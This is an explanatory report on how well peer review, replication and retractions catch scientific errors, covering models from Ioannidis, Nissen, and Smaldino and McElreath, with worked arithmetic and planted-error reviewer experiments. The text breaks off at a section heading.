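# How well peer review and replication catch errors in science, and how AI-generated results could be checked

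## How science checks its claims, and what counts as catching an error

In peer review, other researchers in the field assess a manuscript, usually before a journal or conference accepts it. In replication, researchers repeat a study with new data to see whether they get the published result again. Together with the notices journals publish to correct or withdraw faulty papers, these practices are the main safeguards against error in science. Researchers have studied how well they work by planting errors in manuscripts, repeating published experiments and counting withdrawn papers. AI systems now produce research results too, and anyone who wants to rely on those results needs to know what these checks can and cannot do.

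### Why outsiders depend on the checking

Most people who rely on a scientific claim cannot test it. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig wrote that a layperson has not done the inquiry behind the claim, might not be able to do it even with training, cannot judge the expert's evidence, and may not understand it at all. Hardwig himself believed relativity theory although he could not read the mathematics. He thought such beliefs were rational because a layperson can have good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons. Hardwig denied that the layperson's reasons are evidence for the claim itself, but Almassi argued in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (2007) that they are. On either account, the layperson's reasons are only as good as the inquiry that someone else carried out.

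Hardwig thought an expert's bias or dishonesty was less of a problem for other experts than for laypeople, because peers can test one another's arguments and the biased or dishonest "will be found out". That depends on peers doing the testing, and a few pages later he gave a reason to doubt that they do. Scientists do not repeat each other's experiments, he wrote, unless the experiment is important and something about it seems "fishy". One of his examples was a particle physics paper with 99 authors, whose teams had searched more than two million photographs for 47 events of interest. Many of the authors, he noted, would not know how a given number in it was produced, so they were laypeople about parts of their own paper, as experts are about most of the work they cite.

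Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, asked what a novice can go on when two experts disagree. He listed the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their competence (credentials included), their interests and biases, and their track records. Peer review comes in as a form of other experts' opinion, and Goldman worked out when such an opinion is worth anything. Suppose an author believes a claim and a reviewer agrees. The agreement should raise a novice's confidence only if

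P(reviewer agrees | author believes the claim, claim true) > P(reviewer agrees | author believes the claim, claim false).

A disciple who endorses whatever the guru believes adds no evidence, however reliable the guru is. Someone who agrees 80% of the time regardless of the truth adds none either. The same reasoning applies to a journal's reviewers. If they pass 90% of sound papers and 90% of unsound ones, their approval carries no information. If they pass 90% of sound papers and 45% of unsound ones, their approval doubles the odds that a paper is sound. The value of the label "peer-reviewed" therefore depends on how often reviewers reject unsound papers, which can be measured.

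### The life of a paper

A paper begins as a manuscript that its authors submit to a journal. Many authors also post it as a preprint, a version anyone can read before peer review. An editor first decides, often after only reading the abstract and skimming the rest, whether the manuscript suits the journal and deserves reviewers' time. Selective journals reject a large share of their submissions at this point.

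The editor sends each remaining paper to reviewers, typically two or three unpaid researchers who work on related problems. They have some weeks to respond but usually spend only hours reading the paper and writing the review. They receive the text, the tables and figures, and perhaps a supplement. They seldom see the raw data, and even when the authors supply data and code, few reviewers rerun the analysis.

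Reviewers take much of a paper on trust. According to Public Health Post's *Trust and Verify*, they assume that the data are legitimate and that the study was carried out as described, and they concentrate on its design. Papers also rarely list the analyses that came to nothing, so reviewers can only guess, as KNKX (2014) put it in a piece on psychology, at what happened between the research and the write-up. The historian Melinda Baldwin, interviewed for The Scholarly Kitchen's *Fraud and Peer Review* (2022), does not see detecting fraud as the role of peer review.

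After reading the reviewers' reports, the editor rejects the paper, accepts it or asks for changes. If the editor asks for changes, the authors revise the manuscript and answer the reviewers point by point. The same reviewers may then look again, mainly at the passages they criticized. The process commonly takes months. Rejection rarely ends a manuscript's chances of publication, because its authors can send it to another journal, where the new reviewers usually haven't seen the earlier reports.

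Checking a paper after publication is voluntary. Readers write to the authors, post comments or send the journal a critical letter, sometimes years later. A few ask for the data and redo the calculations. Another team may attempt a replication, which takes months or years and needs its own funding. If an error comes to light, the journal can publish a correction, which amends part of the paper without withdrawing it, or a retraction, which means readers should no longer rely on the paper's findings. Editors often wait for the authors' university to investigate before they retract a paper, which can also take years. Only a small share of papers are ever corrected or retracted.

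### Kinds of error

"Error" covers several things that have little in common, and a check that works for one can be useless for another. In an imaginary trial, researchers randomly assign 120 adults either to walk for half an hour every evening or to make no change in their habits. All of them keep sleep diaries. The walkers sleep 22 minutes longer a night on average, and the researchers report the difference as statistically significant.

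| Kind of error | How it could happen in the sleep trial | Who or what could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Slip in calculation | Someone types 450 minutes for 45 | Anyone who recalculates from the data; a reviewer only if the printed numbers clash |
| Flawed design | Walkers know that the researchers hope for longer sleep, and they fill in their own diaries | A reviewer, from the methods section |
| False positive from a sound study | By luck of the draw, more good sleepers land in the walking group | A replication with new participants |
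| Unsupported conclusion | The authors recommend walking for insomnia, though no participant had it | The editor, a reviewer or any careful reader |
| Fabricated data | An assistant invents diaries for 30 people who dropped out | A colleague who knows; sometimes a close analysis of the raw data |

A false positive is a study result that reports an effect where there is none, and it can occur without anyone making a mistake. If chance put the good sleepers among the walkers, a reviewer could check every line of the paper and rightly find nothing wrong, so it would be unfair to count the case against reviewers. Replication can miss errors too. If the diaries are flawed, a second team that copies the method will probably also get 22 minutes, and the flawed result will look confirmed.

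Fabrication mostly comes to light through whistleblowers. After the case of Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who invented data for dozens of papers, *Scientific Misconduct and the Myth of Self-Correction in Science* examined how a set of known frauds from several disciplines had been discovered. Whistleblowers with inside information had exposed most of them. The set was a convenience sample and included only discovered frauds, so it cannot be used to estimate how many went unreported. Still, the result is consistent with the limits of what reviewers see, since invented data can look the same as real data in a table of averages.

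### Reproducibility, robustness and replicability

Three terms describe how a finding can hold up under checking, and some fields use them in conflicting senses. In this report, reproducibility means that the same data and the same analysis give the published numbers again. To test it, a colleague could run the authors' code on the trial's data file and see whether the result is still 22 minutes. A different result suggests a mistake, or a step that the authors left out of their description.

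Robustness means the same data support the same conclusion under other reasonable analyses. The colleague might drop participants who filled in fewer than five diary pages, compare medians instead of means, or adjust for age. If the difference shrinks to 6 minutes under two of these choices, the original number is still correctly calculated, but the conclusion depends on a choice the authors could just as reasonably have made differently.

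A result is replicable if a new study finds it again with new data. For example, if a trial found that people who walked slept longer, another team could repeat it with 300 adults in another city. If the walkers in the new trial sleep no longer than the controls, the first result may have been a fluke, but the second team may also have missed a real effect or studied people who respond differently.

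A result can pass one of these tests and fail the next. The result from the assistant's invented diaries would reproduce perfectly, since the computer gives the same average every time, and it might well hold up under other analyses. Sharing data and code makes the first two tests much easier, but it doesn't show that the effect exists outside the 120 people in the file.

### Detection rates and false alarms

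Judging how well a reviewer or a checking method catches errors requires two numbers, the detection rate and the number of false alarms. The detection rate is the share of the errors present that the reviewer or method reports. A false alarm is a reported error that is not an error. If a manuscript has ten errors and a reviewer makes eight objections, three of them correct, the reviewer has a detection rate of 30% and has raised five false alarms. Nobody knows how many errors an ordinary manuscript contains, so experimenters use planted errors, which they insert on purpose, and count how many the reviewers notice.

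The detection rate alone is easy to inflate, because a checker who objects to every sentence will miss no errors. False alarms matter more the rarer real errors are. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) illustrates this with a screening test for mild cognitive impairment that detects 80% of the people who have the condition and clears 95% of those who do not. If 100 people in 10,000 have the condition, the test flags 80 of them along with 495 healthy people, so 86% of the positive results are wrong. Similarly, if a checker with the same rates read 10,000 statements in scientific papers, 100 of them mistaken, it would raise 575 objections, of which about one in seven would be justified.

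### How many positive findings are true

Colquhoun used the screening test to introduce a problem with experiments. Many fields call a result positive, or "statistically significant", when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no effect. At this threshold, 5% of tests of non-existent effects come out positive by chance, but this does not mean that 5% of positive findings are false.

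That share depends on two other quantities. Statistical power is the chance that a study finds an effect of a given size if the effect exists. The other is the share of tested hypotheses that are true to begin with. Call this share π and the threshold α. Then

share of positive findings that are true = (π × power) / (π × power + (1 − π) × α).

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, wrote the same formula with R, the ratio of true to false hypotheses, instead of π. In his version, a positive finding is more likely true than false when power × R is greater than α.

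Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, so π is 10% and R is 1/9. With 80% power, they detect 80 of the 100 real effects. Of the 900 false hypotheses, 5% (45) also test positive, so 64% of the 125 positive findings are true. With 35% power, they detect only 35 real effects but still get 45 false positives, so only 44% of the positive findings are true.

The lower figure is realistic. Stanley, Carter and Doucouliagos estimated median power at slightly above 36% across 200 psychology meta-analyses covering nearly 8,000 papers, a result cited in *A Systematic Review on the Evolution of Power Analysis Practices*. *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, a 2026 review of more than 500 studies, still describes low power as a problem in that field and across psychology.

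Selective publication makes matters worse for readers. In the 80% case, the 1,000 tests also produce 875 negative results, of which 855 are correct. If journals print only the positive results, the share of true findings among them stays the same, but readers never see the negative ones.

More untrue hypotheses gain published support when several teams test the same idea. If ten teams test each hypothesis and only positive results are published, about 360 of the 900 untrue hypotheses will have at least one positive study behind them, as will nearly all of the 100 true ones. This can happen even if every one of those studies is done correctly.

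Authors who know that negative results are hard to publish also have a motive to keep analysing until something turns up. Ioannidis represented this by a bias term, u, the proportion of analyses that should have come out negative but are reported as positive. In the example, setting u to 10% lowers the share of findings that are true from 64% to 39% at high power and from 44% to 24% at low power. Significant results also overstate effects on average, because a study that happens to overestimate an effect is more likely to cross the threshold. In Colquhoun's simulations, with power near 80%, a true difference of 1.0 averaged 1.14 among the significant results. Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022), in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, found that the exaggeration grows as power falls.

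How much of this describes real science depends on π, the share of tested hypotheses that are true, which nobody knows. Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015), in *A counterview of 'An investigation of the false discovery rate'*, called the 10% figure "wholly unrealistic" but admitted that they did not know the true value either. If half of all tested hypotheses are true, 6% of positive findings are false at 80% power and about 12% at 35% power, before accounting for any bias.

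Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, argued that Ioannidis's case for most findings being false is partly circular, because his model weakens the evidence from every study so severely that none can count for much. Ioannidis (2007), in his *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, answered that the share of true findings in his examples ranged from 0.1% to 85%, and that even without bias it is probably below half for most research other than large or randomized studies. But without bias, that share depends on statistical power and on the starting odds that a hypothesis is true, and nobody has measured those odds.

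Another complaint is that Ioannidis's formula treats effects as either present or absent, when they vary in size. Neves and colleagues replaced the two categories with a continuous range of effect sizes and kept his other assumptions. For a well-powered randomized trial with little bias, the share of true findings fell from 85% to as low as 76%, depending on the distribution they chose, and most of his other scenarios stayed below half. The formula's results therefore don't depend much on the simplification. They do depend on the inputs, and the claim that most published findings are false needs inputs that may hold in exploratory genetics and fail in large drug trials.

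The same arithmetic explains why scientists value replication. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, accepted Ioannidis's conclusion and showed that repeated positive results raise the share of findings that are true. If an independent team with 80% power retests all 125 positives in the example, about 64 of the 80 true ones and only two or three of the 45 false ones will pass again, so about 97% of the twice-positive findings are true. With 35% power in both rounds, the share is still 84%. These gains occur only if the second team does not share the first team's flaws and publishes whatever it finds.

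## Three views on whether science corrects itself

Retesting can raise the share of positive findings that are true from about two thirds to nearly all, but only if somebody does it and publishes the outcome. Researchers disagree about how reliably that happens. Some believe that scientists eventually find the errors that matter, because they build on important results and notice when those results fail. Others believe that scientists correct errors only when they benefit from doing so. Critics of journal peer review think that the benefits of review before publication don't justify the resources it takes, and would prefer to publish papers first and criticize them afterwards. These views can overlap, since a person can distrust a journal's reviewers but trust later readers to find errors.

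### Errors that matter come to light

In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton listed "organized scepticism" among the norms of science, meaning that scientists withhold judgment on a claim until they have examined the evidence. He also thought they were obliged to share their findings with one another. Together these norms lead scientists to check one another's results without anyone having to arrange it. A scientist earns recognition when others use her results, and those users are well placed to discover errors. If a laboratory wrongly reports that a compound blocks a certain enzyme, and twenty other laboratories buy the compound to block it, some of them will soon find that the enzyme still works.

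On this view, a literature can contain many errors and do little harm, as long as the influential ones are corrected. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* (2019) divides published claims by whether they are valid and whether the field accepts them. An invalid claim that everyone ignores is "irrelevant". An invalid claim that becomes received wisdom belongs to the "reign of error", such as the belief that stress causes ulcers. Doctors gave up that belief after researchers traced most ulcers to other causes, chiefly a bacterium. Optimists can cite this as a successful correction, though pessimists can object that it took decades.

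Accepted claims also seldom rest on one experiment. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) describes how biologists came to accept that an enzyme called Dicer starts RNA interference, a process by which cells silence genes. One group based the claim on work with fruit fly cells and embryo extracts. Other laboratories, working with yeast, a roundworm, a plant, mice and humans, then tested parts of it, such as whether Dicer binds and cuts double-stranded RNA, and whether a different enzyme destroys the targeted messenger RNA. If the claim had been false, one of these results would probably have contradicted it. Nissen and colleagues think such contradictions can undo even a false claim that a field has already accepted, because editors are interested in results that resolve a contradiction, even negative ones.

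Alberts and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Correction in Science at Work*, took cases in which scientists find and fix flaws as evidence that the safeguards work. Shiffrin, Börner and Stigler (2018), in *Scientific Progress Despite Irreproducibility*, argued that science has always progressed rapidly while producing many invalid reports, and that remedies could slow this progress if institutions applied them everywhere. Fanelli (2018), in *Is Science Really Facing a Reproducibility Crisis, and Do We Need It To?*, agreed that unreliable research is a problem but denied that it distorts most of the literature or is getting worse.

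Self-correction depends on people telling others what they notice. A laboratory that cannot get a compound to work may blame its own technique, switch to another and publish nothing, so the next laboratory starts from the same false belief. Good Science Project's *When Does Science Self-Correct?* reports that researchers in psychology and economics keep citing influential findings after replications fail, mostly without mentioning the failure.

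In *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting* (2012), Ioannidis denied that science corrects itself by default and called its obvious progress weak evidence for self-correction. A field can advance despite many false claims, and it might have advanced faster without them. The view that science corrects itself "in time" also sets no deadline, so if a false claim has stood for ten years, an optimist can still expect the correction in the eleventh. Meanwhile, doctors may be treating patients based on that claim.

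### Failed replications without bad science

Optimists have to explain why so many replications fail. In *Understanding the Replication Crisis as a Base Rate Fallacy*, the philosopher Bird (2021) argued that many would fail even if the science were of high quality. If most of the hypotheses that a field tests are false, well-run experiments with a 5% significance threshold will support many false ones. He thinks people who find this shocking have ignored the base rate (π in the earlier formula).

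In the earlier example, with a base rate of 10% and 80% power, a second, equally competent team fails to confirm 59 of the 125 positive findings, or 47%, although neither team did anything wrong. Sixteen of those 59 findings are real effects that the second team missed.

Ulrich and Miller (2020), in *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability*, included these practices in a statistical model and found that the base rate of true effects was still the major influence on how many results replicate. They gave the search for effective drugs as an example of a field where true effects are rare. In a shorter piece, *Failed replications only to be expected*, Bird concluded that a failed replication may reflect bad luck rather than bad science. He still wanted scientists to think less of journals that refuse to publish replications.

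Twardy (2023), in *Misunderstanding the replication crisis*, a response to Bird's abstract, objected that Bird had only restated the problem. Autzen (2022), in *Is the replication crisis a base-rate fallacy?*, called the explanation incomplete and argued that a simple base-rate model misses some of the methodological lessons of the debate. The arithmetic supports the charge of incompleteness, because a low base rate yields many false positives only when the threshold is lenient. The 5% level therefore does not suit a field that tests unlikely hypotheses. If the researchers in the example required a p-value below 0.005, and enlarged their studies to keep 80% power, they would get four or five false positives instead of 45, and about 95% of their positive findings would be true.

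Bird concedes much of this. He suggested larger studies with stricter thresholds, and in the abstract of his talk in Error Statistics' *January 28 Phil Stat Forum* (2021) he calls the unthinking use of significance tests a leading cause of replication failure in certain fields. His argument is a good defence of individual researchers against the charge of sloppiness. It is less reassuring to outsiders, because 36% of the positive findings in the example are false however careful the researchers were.

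### Publishing first and replicating what attracts interest

Correction takes time and money, so scientists might do well to limit it to findings that somebody cares about. Lewandowsky and Oberauer (2020), in *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, tested this idea by simulating a research community. The simulated investigators ran 100 experiments on a grid of 100 possible effects, of which 9% on average were real. Under a "private" regime, each investigator repeated every significant result and published it only if it replicated. Under a "public" regime, investigators published significant results at once, and the community replicated the ones it found interesting. Lewandowsky and Oberauer modeled interest using the citation record of psychology papers, and a finding was likely to count as interesting if its simulated citations put it in the top tenth.

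At 80% power, 100 experiments produce about seven true positives and four or five false ones. The private regime needs about twelve repetitions to check them all, while the public regime needs one or two. Both regimes yield the same number of true and interesting effects, so the public one saves about ten experiments per 100.

The saving grew when a good theory guided the choice of experiments, because investigators then found more effects and had to repeat every one under the private regime. With a perfect theory, the private regime took nearly 40% more experiments. It took at least 50% more when investigators also repeated experiments that gave strong evidence of no effect. Lewandowsky and Oberauer then raised the false positive rate to 20%, to imitate researchers who keep analysing until something is significant. More false effects survived replication, but the saving remained. It disappears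 only if the community finds every result equally interesting.

The saving has a drawback for readers, since nearly 40% of the papers published under the public regime are false and most of them are never tested again. Lewandowsky and Oberauer recognize the danger, especially for clinical trials, and propose that journals publish unreplicated findings provisionally, with an embargo of perhaps a year on citation and media coverage. Scientists who replicated a finding would become co-authors of the permanent version. If a replication failed, the journal would withdraw the provisional paper and credit the replicators. If nobody tried to replicate the finding, the paper would become permanent with a note that it had attracted no interest.

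The simulation also assumes that scientists replicate the interesting findings and that everyone learns the result, which pessimists dispute. In the public regime, the community retests about a tenth of published findings, but *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) cites an estimate that researchers replicate less than 1% of psychological research.

### Correction where it pays

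Pessimists begin with career incentives, which they think discourage replication. A scientist who spends a year repeating someone else's experiment loses a year of her own research. If the replication succeeds, editors may find it dull, and if it fails, the original authors may dispute it. Smaldino and McElreath note that the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* long refused to publish failed replications of studies it had published.

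Authors have little reason to correct themselves either. Rohrer (2021), in *A self-correcting fallacy*, wrote that many psychologists who face flaws in their own published work say nothing about them. They may run new studies to a higher standard but leave the old papers as they are. The frauds described earlier fit this account, since insiders exposed most of them.

Vazire and Holcombe (2022), in *Where Are the Self-Correcting Mechanisms in Science?*, argued that those who claim science corrects itself must show that it does. They would call a field self-correcting only if outsiders can see that its data and methods are open and that its scientists actually carry out and publish criticism. They expected fields to differ widely, and judged that psychology and biomedicine fell far short of this standard.

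A statistical version of the optimists' claim is that as experiments accumulate, a meta-analysis, which pools their results, should settle on the true size of an effect. Romero (2016), in *Can the Behavioral Sciences Self-Correct?*, tested this by simulating research communities. The outcome depended on whether laboratories could afford large studies, whether experimenters leaned towards one result, and which results journals published.

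A version of the sleep trial shows how these conditions interact. Suppose an evening walk really adds 10 minutes of sleep, and small trials have a standard error of 10 minutes, meaning that their estimates typically miss the truth by about that much. A trial must then find a difference of about 20 minutes to reach significance. If journals publish only the significant trials, the published estimates average about 25 minutes, more than twice the true effect, and a thousand more trials won't change that average. If journals publish every trial, the average settles at 10, with no change in statistical method. If journals remain selective but each trial enrols eleven times as many people, the standard error falls to 3 minutes and the average to 10.5.

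Bruner and Holman (2018), in *Self-Correction in Science*, answered that Romero had misunderstood what self-correction is. In their view, it requires a norm of seeking the truth and a commitment to developing new methods of inference. For example, a meta-analyst who suspects that journals suppress negative results can estimate how many are missing and adjust the average downwards. This is a fair answer to the claim that a biased literature must mislead forever, but somebody still has to develop such methods and persuade a field to use them, so correction still depends on what scientists choose to work on. In his dissertation, *The Social Epistemology of Scientific Self-Correction* (2016), Romero recommended a division of labour that would make replication the job of particular people.

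### How a false claim becomes an accepted fact

Nissen and colleagues modeled what happens to a single claim when journals hold back negative results. In the model, researchers test the claim repeatedly, usually by different experiments. A test of a false claim comes out positive with probability α, and a test of a true claim comes out negative with probability β, so the power is 1 − β. Journals publish every positive result but only a fraction of the negative ones. Readers see only the published results and update their belief by Bayes' theorem as if nothing were missing. Under strict standards, testing continues until belief in the claim rises above 99.9% and the field accepts it as fact, or falls below 0.1% and the field rejects it.

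Take α = 5% and β = 40%, and let readers start undecided, at odds of 1 to 1. Each published positive result multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by

(1 − β) / α = 0.60 / 0.05 = 12,

and each published negative result multiplies them by

β / (1 − α) = 0.40 / 0.95 ≈ 0.42.

Three positive results in a row are therefore enough to accept a claim, while rejecting one takes eight consecutive negative results. This difference is reasonable in itself, because false claims rarely yield positive results and true claims often yield negative ones. But it becomes dangerous when negative results go unpublished.

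Suppose that the claim is false and that researchers test it 100 times, with the expected five positive and 95 negative outcomes.

| Share of negative results published | Published results (positive, negative) | Change in readers' odds that the false claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5, 95 | Fall to practically zero |
| 20% | 5, 19 | Fall by a factor of about 55 |
| 15% | 5, about 14 | Hardly change |
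| 10% | 5, 9 or 10 | Rise by a factor of about 67 |
| 5% | 5, about 5 | Rise by a factor of about 4,000 |

If negative results are less than about 15% as likely to be published as positive ones, the average new paper on a false claim makes readers more confident in it, so further research makes the error worse. Luck in the first few results also matters, so Nissen and colleagues computed the outcomes over all possible sequences of results. They concluded that, with these error rates, a false claim is likely to become accepted unless negative results are at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones. True claims were almost always accepted, regardless of how often negative results were published.

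Some fields may be below that threshold. Nissen and colleagues cite a study of antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, in which 37 of 38 positive trials were published as positive, but only three of 24 negative trials were published as negative. Another five negative trials were published as if they were positive.

The share of negative results that journals need to publish to keep the average paper from misleading readers depends on the quality of the experiments. With 80% power, journals need to publish only about 9%. If the false positive rate is 25%, they need to publish about 29%. If the rate is 25% but readers believe it is 5%, as happens when researchers try many analyses and report the best, they need to publish about 59%. In that last case, readers can still come to accept a false claim even if journals publish every result.

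Demanding more evidence does not reliably prevent the field from accepting false claims. Under a stricter standard, more papers must appear before the field reaches a conclusion, so the outcome depends less on chance and more on the average effect of each paper. When journals publish too few negative results, that average favours the false claim. In the model with a 25% false positive rate, a stricter standard led the field to accept false claims more often whenever journals published less than about 30% of negative results.

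Readers in the model go wrong because they don't account for unpublished negative results. If they knew that only 10% of negative results are published, they would multiply their odds that a claim is true by 2.7 for each positive paper, instead of by 12, and divide them by ten for each negative one. Nissen and colleagues defend their assumption by arguing that researchers can rarely estimate how strong publication bias is in their field.

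Nissen and colleagues raise some of the best objections to their own model. Editors like surprising results, and a negative result is surprising when everyone believes the claim. When they let the publication rate of negative results rise with belief in the claim, false claims were accepted much less often. They think something like this happened in evolutionary ecology, where early papers on a link between bodily symmetry and mating success all reported strong associations, and a growing share of later ones found none. Researchers may also lose interest in a doubtful claim before it is accepted as fact, or require less evidence to reject a claim than to accept it.

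The model covers modest claims that a field settles with one or two dozen studies. Nissen and colleagues explicitly exclude the human causes of climate change and the link between smoking and cancer, which rest on huge bodies of research and have survived well-funded attempts to discredit them.

### Why careless laboratories can multiply

Smaldino and McElreath attributed the poor methods to the way laboratories pass on their habits. Laboratories differ in their habits, and the ones that publish most train the most successful students, who take those habits with them. Habits that produce many papers therefore spread, even if nobody cheats or intends it. As evidence, they offered 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was 24% and did not rise over the period, although methodologists had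 complained about low power since 1962.

Their simulation has 100 laboratories. Each has a level of effort, e, between 1 and 100, which stands for all the care that keeps false positives down. For a laboratory with power W,

false positive rate = W / (1 + (1 − W) × e).

Effort takes time, so a careful laboratory starts fewer studies. A result on a new hypothesis counts as publishable only if it is positive, and 10% of new hypotheses are true. With power fixed at 80%, their formulas give the following.

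| Effort | False positive rate | New findings published per 100 time steps | Share of those findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

After each time step, one of the older laboratories closes and a high-scoring laboratory founds a new one, which inherits its parent's methods with small random changes. All laboratories started with an effort of 75. Over a million time steps, effort fell to a low level, and by the end most published findings were false.

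Smaldino and McElreath then made conditions as favourable to replication as they could. Journals accepted every replication and gave it half the credit of a new finding, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing it. Effort still fell. When they fixed replications at half of all studies, effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum. Heavy punishment can make careless laboratories score worse on average than careful ones, but the careless laboratories that escape detection have the highest scores of all. The next generation of laboratories comes from these top scorers, so the average has little effect on how effort evolves.

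The paper later needed correcting. In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) report that Kohrt rebuilt the model from its published description without looking at the original code. He reproduced four of the five figures he tried to match. The fifth differed because the original program had always used the starting rate of replication, even where laboratories were supposed to evolve their own.

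In the corrected model, laboratories turned almost entirely to replication for a while, because quick, careless replications were certain to be published. They returned to new findings once effort had fallen so low that careless new research was rewarded more. The original conclusion held, and Smaldino and McElreath published a correction in September 2023, seven years after the paper. Kohrt and colleagues doubted that a simple review of the code would have caught the mistake. An optimist can count this as a success for self-correction, but it required rebuilding the whole model, which few scientists have a professional reason to attempt.

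The model's conclusion depends on the assumptions that carelessness raises output and that output decides careers. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that committees also weigh the quality of a candidate's work and her reputation among peers, and that in some fields this may be enough to keep standards up. They did not systematically test how much the result depends on the numbers they chose.

Stewart and Plotkin (2021), in *The Natural Selection of Good Science*, changed the model by letting laboratories spend effort on theory, which helps them pick hypotheses that are more likely to be true. They found that careful work could then prevail even without replication. In *Open science and modified funding lotteries* (2019), Smaldino and two colleagues found that false discoveries fell when funders drew lots among the proposals that met a standard of rigour, and fell further when journals also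 published negative results. Both replies keep the mechanism, but its outcome depends on how institutions hire and fund.

### Scrutiny after publication instead of before

Richard Smith, a former editor of the *British Medical Journal*, complained in 2006 that there was little evidence that peer review was effective and a great deal of evidence of its defects. Heesen and Bright (2021) quote him in *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* and build a proposal on his complaint. They begin with the time that reviewing takes away from research. *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, by Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues, cites an estimate that scientists spent well over 100 million hours on reviewing in 2020. It also cites typical delays of 9 to 18 months between submission and publication. During that time other teams cannot build on the work and may duplicate it without knowing.

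Under the proposal, scientists would decide for themselves when a paper is ready and post it on a public server, and that would count as publication. Other scientists would comment, and the authors could post revised versions. Journals would select from work that is already public, using reviewers if they wished. Parts of mathematics and physics already work almost this way, and Heesen and Bright observe that those fields still function.

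They judge abolishing review before publication by whether it would help scientists produce more knowledge in less time. They expect results to circulate sooner and editors to lose some of their power as gatekeepers. They expect little change in the detection of fraud or in how well readers can tell good papers from bad. They think the evidence is too thin to say whether outsiders would lose a guarantee they need, or whether unknown scientists would still find readers. Because none of these effects clearly favours the present system, they conclude that abolishing review before publication is the better choice on current evidence, however the effects are weighted.

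That reasoning in effect gives the undecided items no weight. If the guarantee to outsiders proved valuable, it could outweigh saving several months, and it matters most to people who cannot judge a paper themselves. Heesen and Bright acknowledge this uncertainty and call for research on it.

In *The Rise and Fall of Peer Review* (2022), the psychologist Adam Mastroianni gave a different reason for publishing everything. He thinks scientific progress depends on the best work, so keeping out bad papers gains little, while rejecting one brilliant paper loses a lot. This may be right about science over a century, but a patient can still be harmed when a doctor relies on a single faulty trial.

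Open comment could also sort papers better than a journal does. Arvan, Bright and Heesen (2022) argue this in *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, using a mathematical result about voting. If each reviewer is right more often than not, and reviewers err independently, a majority of a large group is more likely to be right than a majority of a small one. When each is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of 25 is right 85%. Open comment cannot assess a paper that nobody comments on, and the gain from more reviewers shrinks or vanishes if commenters read one another and repeat the first one's mistake, because shared errors do not cancel out.

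Defenders of the present system dispute both the costs and the benefits. Rowbottom's reply, *Peer review may not be such a bad idea* (2022), argues that Heesen and Bright leave out the cost of switching systems and overlook biases that prepublication review can avoid. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know the author's name has to judge the paper, whereas readers of a public server see the name first. Bright and Heesen themselves have described how public attention goes to people who already have it.

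Smith's confidence came partly from experiments in which he had sent reviewers papers with planted errors. Trisha Greenhalgh and Lisa Wells disagreed with him in letters to *Times Higher Education*. Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care, had unknowingly been one of his reviewers. She had told the editors that the paper had several fatal flaws, listed three, and offered a fuller report, which they never requested, so a count of the errors she listed would understate what she had seen. She also thought Smith had treated reviewing as a technical search for errors when it is a scholarly judgment. Wells responded to his suggestion that the internet could sort good papers from bad. She wrote that the preprint server used by physicists and mathematicians holds both, and that readers must know the subject to tell them apart. Specialists can do that, which may be why the arrangement suits them,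 but laypeople and journalists cannot.

Elton, in *A Defense of Peer Review*, admits that junk gets past the reviewers of top journals but would rather strengthen peer review than replace it. Porsdam Mann and colleagues also think the social functions of peer review would be hard to replace outright. These arguments depend on the assumption that an imperfect filter is better than none, and they don't show that reviewers catch many errors.

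### Facts that bear on the dispute

Much of this disagreement depends on things that researchers can measure. The case for moving review to after publication is stronger if reviewers detect few of the errors in the papers they review, and weaker if their verdicts still separate better papers from worse or if authors improve their papers in response. Bird and his critics need to know how often a failed replication means that the original finding was false. The optimists' account requires scientists to change what they cite and believe after a failed replication, and the models of pessimists such as Smaldino and McElreath leave open how strongly real incentives work against that. Readers who don't know a published paper's history depend on journals to mark the bad ones, so it also matters how much flawed work journals correct or retract, and how long they take.

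## How many errors reviewers find

Most of the evidence on how many errors reviewers find comes from experiments in which medical journal editors planted errors in a clinical trial report and sent it to their own reviewers. The average reviewer reported at most about a third of the errors.

### Two experiments from 1998

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* (*BMJ*) had accepted but not yet printed, and added eight weaknesses to its methods, analysis and interpretation. They sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers, and 221 returned a report. On average, these reviewers commented on two of the eight weaknesses. In *Peer review*, a chapter written as a dialogue between an editor and Socrates, Martyn (2011) adds that a few reviewers picked up four or five and quite a lot picked up none.

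The experiment mainly tested whether reviewers do better when they do not know who wrote the paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made a difference, and the group averages ranged only from 1.7 to 2.1 errors. One group received the paper in the journal's usual way and did not know about the experiment. It did no better or worse than the others, so the artificial setting probably did not cause the low scores.

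In the same year, for *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, Baxt and colleagues invented a trial in which the heart drug propranolol appeared to relieve migraine. They put 10 major and 13 minor errors into the report and sent it to all the reviewers of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The 203 who replied missed about two thirds of the major errors, and 68% failed to notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

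### The *BMJ* training trial

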